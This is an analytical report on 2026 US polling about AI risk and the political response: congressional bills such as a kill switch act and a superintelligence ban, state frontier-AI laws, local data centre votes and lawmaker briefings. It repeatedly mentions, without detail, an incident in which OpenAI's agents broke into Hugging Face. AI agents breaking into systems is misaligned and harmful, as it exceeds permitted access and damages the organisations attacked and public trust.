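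The 73 percent probably includes many people who are not worried about loss of control. When the pollsters asked which danger concerned people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. Someone who fears that a terrorist will use AI to design a virus could also say that AI threatens human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from September 18, separated the two dangers and found that most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people. They wanted its development slowed but not stopped.

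In late September, the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters directly about superintelligence, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. The definition helped because President Trump had just started calling all AI "super intelligence". Fifty-eight percent opposed companies building superintelligence, and 61 percent thought people would keep little or no control over it, according to Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*.

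Answers about the pace of AI depended heavily on the question. In a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, half thought AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). In an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 64 percent said it was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). When Quinnipiac offered four options for what companies should do, 30 percent of people chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety and 47 percent chose to slow down, a total of 77 percent. Because the questions differed, these three results do not establish a steep rise in alarm within a single month.

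Few of the autumn questions had been asked before, so most of the results can't show a trend. Quinnipiac did repeat a question from March 30 on whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Fifty-three percent expected more harm, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed. Between the two surveys, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and Coxon had resigned, but the question is a poor test of whether those events made people more afraid of where AI is heading, because a person can have become more afraid and still find chatbots useful every day. Quinnipiac gives no earlier figure for the question on human survival, so the 73 percent may be an increase, or opinion may already have been at that level.

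Fifty-three percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact in 2026, up from 41 percent when the same question was asked a year earlier (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026, *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*). Democrats accounted for much of the increase.

Voters worried about AI had no obvious party to vote for. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans in the AP-NORC survey thought AI was developing too quickly, but 39 percent of all adults trusted neither party to handle it well. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51 percent agreed with neither party's AI policies. A Reuters/Ipsos poll published on October 7 found that most voters wanted new regulations and thought both the Trump administration and Congress were taking the risks too lightly (Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress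 Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026)).

### How many people named AI without prompting

The best measure of salience is Gallup's monthly open-ended question about the most important problem facing the country. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no separate category for AI. The closest is "advancement of computers/technology", which less than 1 percent of respondents named from May to July and 1 percent named from August to October. By comparison, 26 percent named the government and 17 percent the cost of living.

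Gallup usually interviews about 1,000 people, so 1 percent is about ten of them. If the true share had risen to 3 percent by October, a simple random sample of that size would have rounded to 1 percent only about once in a thousand times. If it had risen to 2 percent, that would have happened about one time in ten. The surge in attention therefore did not make AI a leading public concern, but it may have had an effect too small for Gallup to detect. Gallup may also have counted some answers about AI under other categories, such as "AI is taking our jobs" under unemployment.

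Few voters chose AI as a top issue even when surveys listed it as an option. In Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), conducted in May, 1 percent of 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts said AI should be Congress's top priority. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1 percent called it the biggest issue facing the country and another 3 percent called it the second biggest. Both figures were 2 percent in Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026).

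These surveys came before Coxon's posts, but AI ranked last of 13 issues in the September poll that Gold reported. That poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician who campaigns for AI regulation, so its sponsor is unlikely to have wanted that result. On election day, November 3, about four in ten voters named the economy as the top issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026)), which left about three in ten for everything else.

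The polls give little sign that many people chose a candidate because of AI. Senator Bernie Sanders said after the election that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country" (Newsweek, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026), and he may be right about what candidates discussed.

### Congress after September 8

Congress reacted much more strongly than the public's ranking of issues would suggest. In April, only 6 percent of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterms (Punchbowl News, *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026). Within three days of Coxon's first post, dozens of members, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session.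 Ted Lieu promoted the kill switch bill that he and Nathaniel Moran had proposed in July, after the Hugging Face breach. Moran asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" and said that the country needed AI to flourish.

House leaders showed no such urgency. The House had only four more days in session before the election. Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres and gave no sign of wanting anything broader. Many Democrats spoke of AI as a task for 2027, when they hoped to be in the majority. In the Senate, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

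One senior Democrat on a House committee rejected Coxon's warning, telling Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and adding that making extreme predictions "usually undermines their credibility". This is one person's view, but a warning can reach a lawmaker and make them trust its author less, an effect that view counts don't measure. The same lawmaker still supported a select committee on AI, because its staff could study the subject and save everyone else the time. A campaign for a modest procedural step may therefore win support from people who reject the campaign's reasons for it.

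Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further. On September 23 they unveiled a bill to ban any AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the ban would cover systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify their own functions. Depending on how the department interpreted deception, the ban might cover systems already in use. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the danger of superintelligence, praised the sponsors for taking it seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

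The midterms gave Democrats control of Congress from January. In a letter released on November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper told the two contenders for Democratic leader that the Senate was "acting too slowly" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He suggested a select committee and said that the party should consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without people directing the work. He began with young people's jobs, families' energy bills and farmers' water before mentioning the experts who warn of a catastrophe. The next day, Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating how to set limits on AI quickly.

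The most detailed bills appeared in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The table shows how far these and the earlier proposals had progressed.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do | Status on December 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Make sure that people can shut an AI system down | In committee |
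| Ban and pause | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until safety rules exist | Unveiled, no vote |
| Select committee | Democratic senators Gallego, Luján and Hickenlooper | Give one panel the staff and time to study AI | Not created |
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan (Democrat) | Have independent organisations evaluate models, without binding federal safety standards | Revised text released |
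| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Require a licence before a company releases an advanced model | Newly introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the regulator limit the pace of development | Discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing fears about superintelligence. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, not just before public release. The regulator could also require human oversight of a company's research, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research. *AI 2027* forecasts that an AI will be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027, but most of the bill's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028.

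None of the proposals had become law, though Hashim and colleagues, who favour regulation, reasonably see the move from vague statements to bill text as real progress. Any bill that Congress does not pass before the new Congress convenes in January must start again. The proposals will also compete for time with hearings on whether Nvidia's chips had reached China. Committees in both chambers questioned the company's chief executive about this in the first week of December, and more hearings are likely.

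Despite Trump's and Vance's objections to regulation, the administration moved faster than Congress. The White House's new "SI Force" gave leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that the licences in Schiff's bill would in effect formalise the administration's existing approach to model releases.

### State laws that came before the surge

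California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on the most powerful AI systems before most Americans had heard of Coxon. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main duties.

| Law | Signed | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
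| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | Similar duties, and a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

Illinois legislators normally finish their session at the end of May, so they had probably voted before the Hugging Face breach as well.

California's law, SB 53, began with specialists and one interested legislator. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, published the outline of a bill in September 2023, four months after the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. An affiliate of the Center co-sponsored his full bill, SB 1047, which would have let the state sue developers whose models caused a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. They recommended transparency, incident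 reports and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener wrote SB 53 along those lines.

The 2023 statement had little visible effect on what the public searched for or ranked as important, but the people behind it helped put a bill before a legislature. Wiener might have acted anyway, since ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject. Still, he had a proposal ready early, as Kingdon's model requires. SB 53 was easier to pass than its predecessor because it required less. Leading companies had already promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic endorsed the bill.

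New York's law came from Bores, a former software engineer then in the state assembly, and state senator Andrew Gounardes. Bores later ran for Congress and lost after becoming a leading target of the AI industry. The industry's opposition may not be why he lost, but other legislators will have noticed what happened.

State legislators could act without a nationwide surge of fear because a specialised bill needs only a committed sponsor, a majority that does not object and a governor willing to sign. Public concern was already broad and probably made it easier to vote yes. A federal provision also threatened the state laws and would for years have discouraged states from regulating AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. As of December 2026, none of the three main federal bills would override stronger state laws.

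### The votes on data centres

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures that would restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against the industry in nearly all of them, and its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents mostly cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

Before the election, another poll found that 72 percent of people opposed an AI data centre in their own community (EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026)). Exit polls by CBS News (2026) suggest that data centres also mattered in Ohio's Senate race, where opponents of local construction voted for the Democrat, Sherrod Brown, who won. But Democrats already worry more about AI's environmental effects, so many of these opponents may have planned to vote for Brown anyway.

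Most of the obstacles that made superintelligence seem remote do not apply to data centres. People can see the building, and the cost may appear on their own electricity bill. Downs's calculation also gives them more reason to act, because one vote in a town of a few thousand people is far more likely to decide the result than one letter to Congress, and the gain is personal and soon. These factors can explain the results without assuming that voters believed AI could cause human extinction or were influenced by a viral post.

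The measures might still slow AI a little by making it harder to find sites for new data centres. But a company can build in the next county or another country, and a town that rejects a data centre has no say over what runs in data centres elsewhere.

### Briefing lawmakers directly

ControlAI, the group that called for a ban on superintelligence after the Hugging Face breach, has tried to reach legislators in Britain without first winning over the public. Between late 2024 and May 2025, its staff member Leticia García Martínez briefed more than 70 members of the British Parliament and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), she writes that few were up to date on the subject and that most knew AI mainly from occasionally using chatbots such as ChatGPT.

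ControlAI asked those it met to support a public statement that acknowledges the risk of extinction and calls for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had supported it, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. That was seven months before the Hugging Face breach, and there had been no large shift in public opinion.

In a briefing, unlike in a film or a viral post, the speaker can answer objections, as Soares did at Harvard, and then ask someone who can influence the law for one specific act. A list of colleagues who have already signed makes it safer for lawmakers to speak if they worry that the subject may sound eccentric, much as Hubinger's reply may have done for researchers.

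The results are easy to overrate. The legislators who accepted an invitation may have been the most sympathetic, and well under a tenth of those eligible signed. Signing a statement also requires little of a legislator. The British government had promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models, but it had still not introduced a bill when ControlAI passed 100 supporters. ControlAI could measure the effect of its invitations by inviting a randomly chosen half of a list of lawmakers now and the rest six months later, then comparing how often each half raised the subject in debates in those six months.

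### Separating messages from events

A warning had an effect if something changed that would not have changed had the same events occurred and everyone kept quiet. Nobody can observe that alternative, but pollsters could get closer to it by questioning the same people before and after. Suppose that concern rises from 60 to 70 percent among people who saw Coxon's posts and from 60 to 66 percent among people who did not. The estimated effect of the posts is the difference between the two changes:

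(70 − 60) − (66 − 60) = 4 percentage points.

This comparison works only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. People who follow AI news were more likely both to see the posts and to hear about OpenAI's agents, so some of the change attributed to Coxon could still be due to the breach. None of the autumn polls followed the same people over time, so the remaining evidence is cruder, such as timing and whether the response matches the content of the message.

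The timing of the public data suggests that Coxon had little influence. Gallup's technology category reached 1 percent in August, before he posted, and stayed there through October. The small rise may be due to rounding, and if it is real, the breach is a more likely cause. Answers to the harm-or-good question barely changed between March and late September, so neither the breach nor the warning seems to have changed opinion on that point. The state laws came too early for either to have caused them.

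Coxon's posts do not appear to have driven the data centre votes. He wrote about extinction and the race to superintelligence, while the measures' supporters talked about bills and water. Polls also found that a majority already opposed data centres by March. If his posts had driven the results, opposition would probably have jumped in September and been about as strong in places with no planned construction.

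The timing of the response in Congress suggests that communication helped prompt it. Dozens of members spoke out within three days of Coxon's post, many of them in response to it and to his colleagues' replies. The incident he could cite was already seven weeks old.

| | Before the Hugging Face breach | After it |
|---|---|---|
| No viral warning from an insider | Spring 2026: few congressional staff expect AI to matter in the midterms | Late July: two bipartisan proposals within two days, from eight House members |
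| A viral warning from an insider | February 2026: Sharma resigns from Anthropic, with no comparable reported reaction in Congress | September: dozens of members call for action within three days |

The pattern suggests that the breach and the warning achieved more together than either did alone, but the evidence is weak because the cases in the table differ in other ways. Sharma's letter had less than a tenth of the views of Coxon's post. September was also closer to the election, and Anthropic's chief executive soon joined the call to slow down. The two reactions also differ in effort, since a member can post on X in a minute, while a bill takes staff time and a willing co-sponsor. The response to the breach looks larger than the table implies when measured in bills, because Lieu's kill switch bill dates from July.
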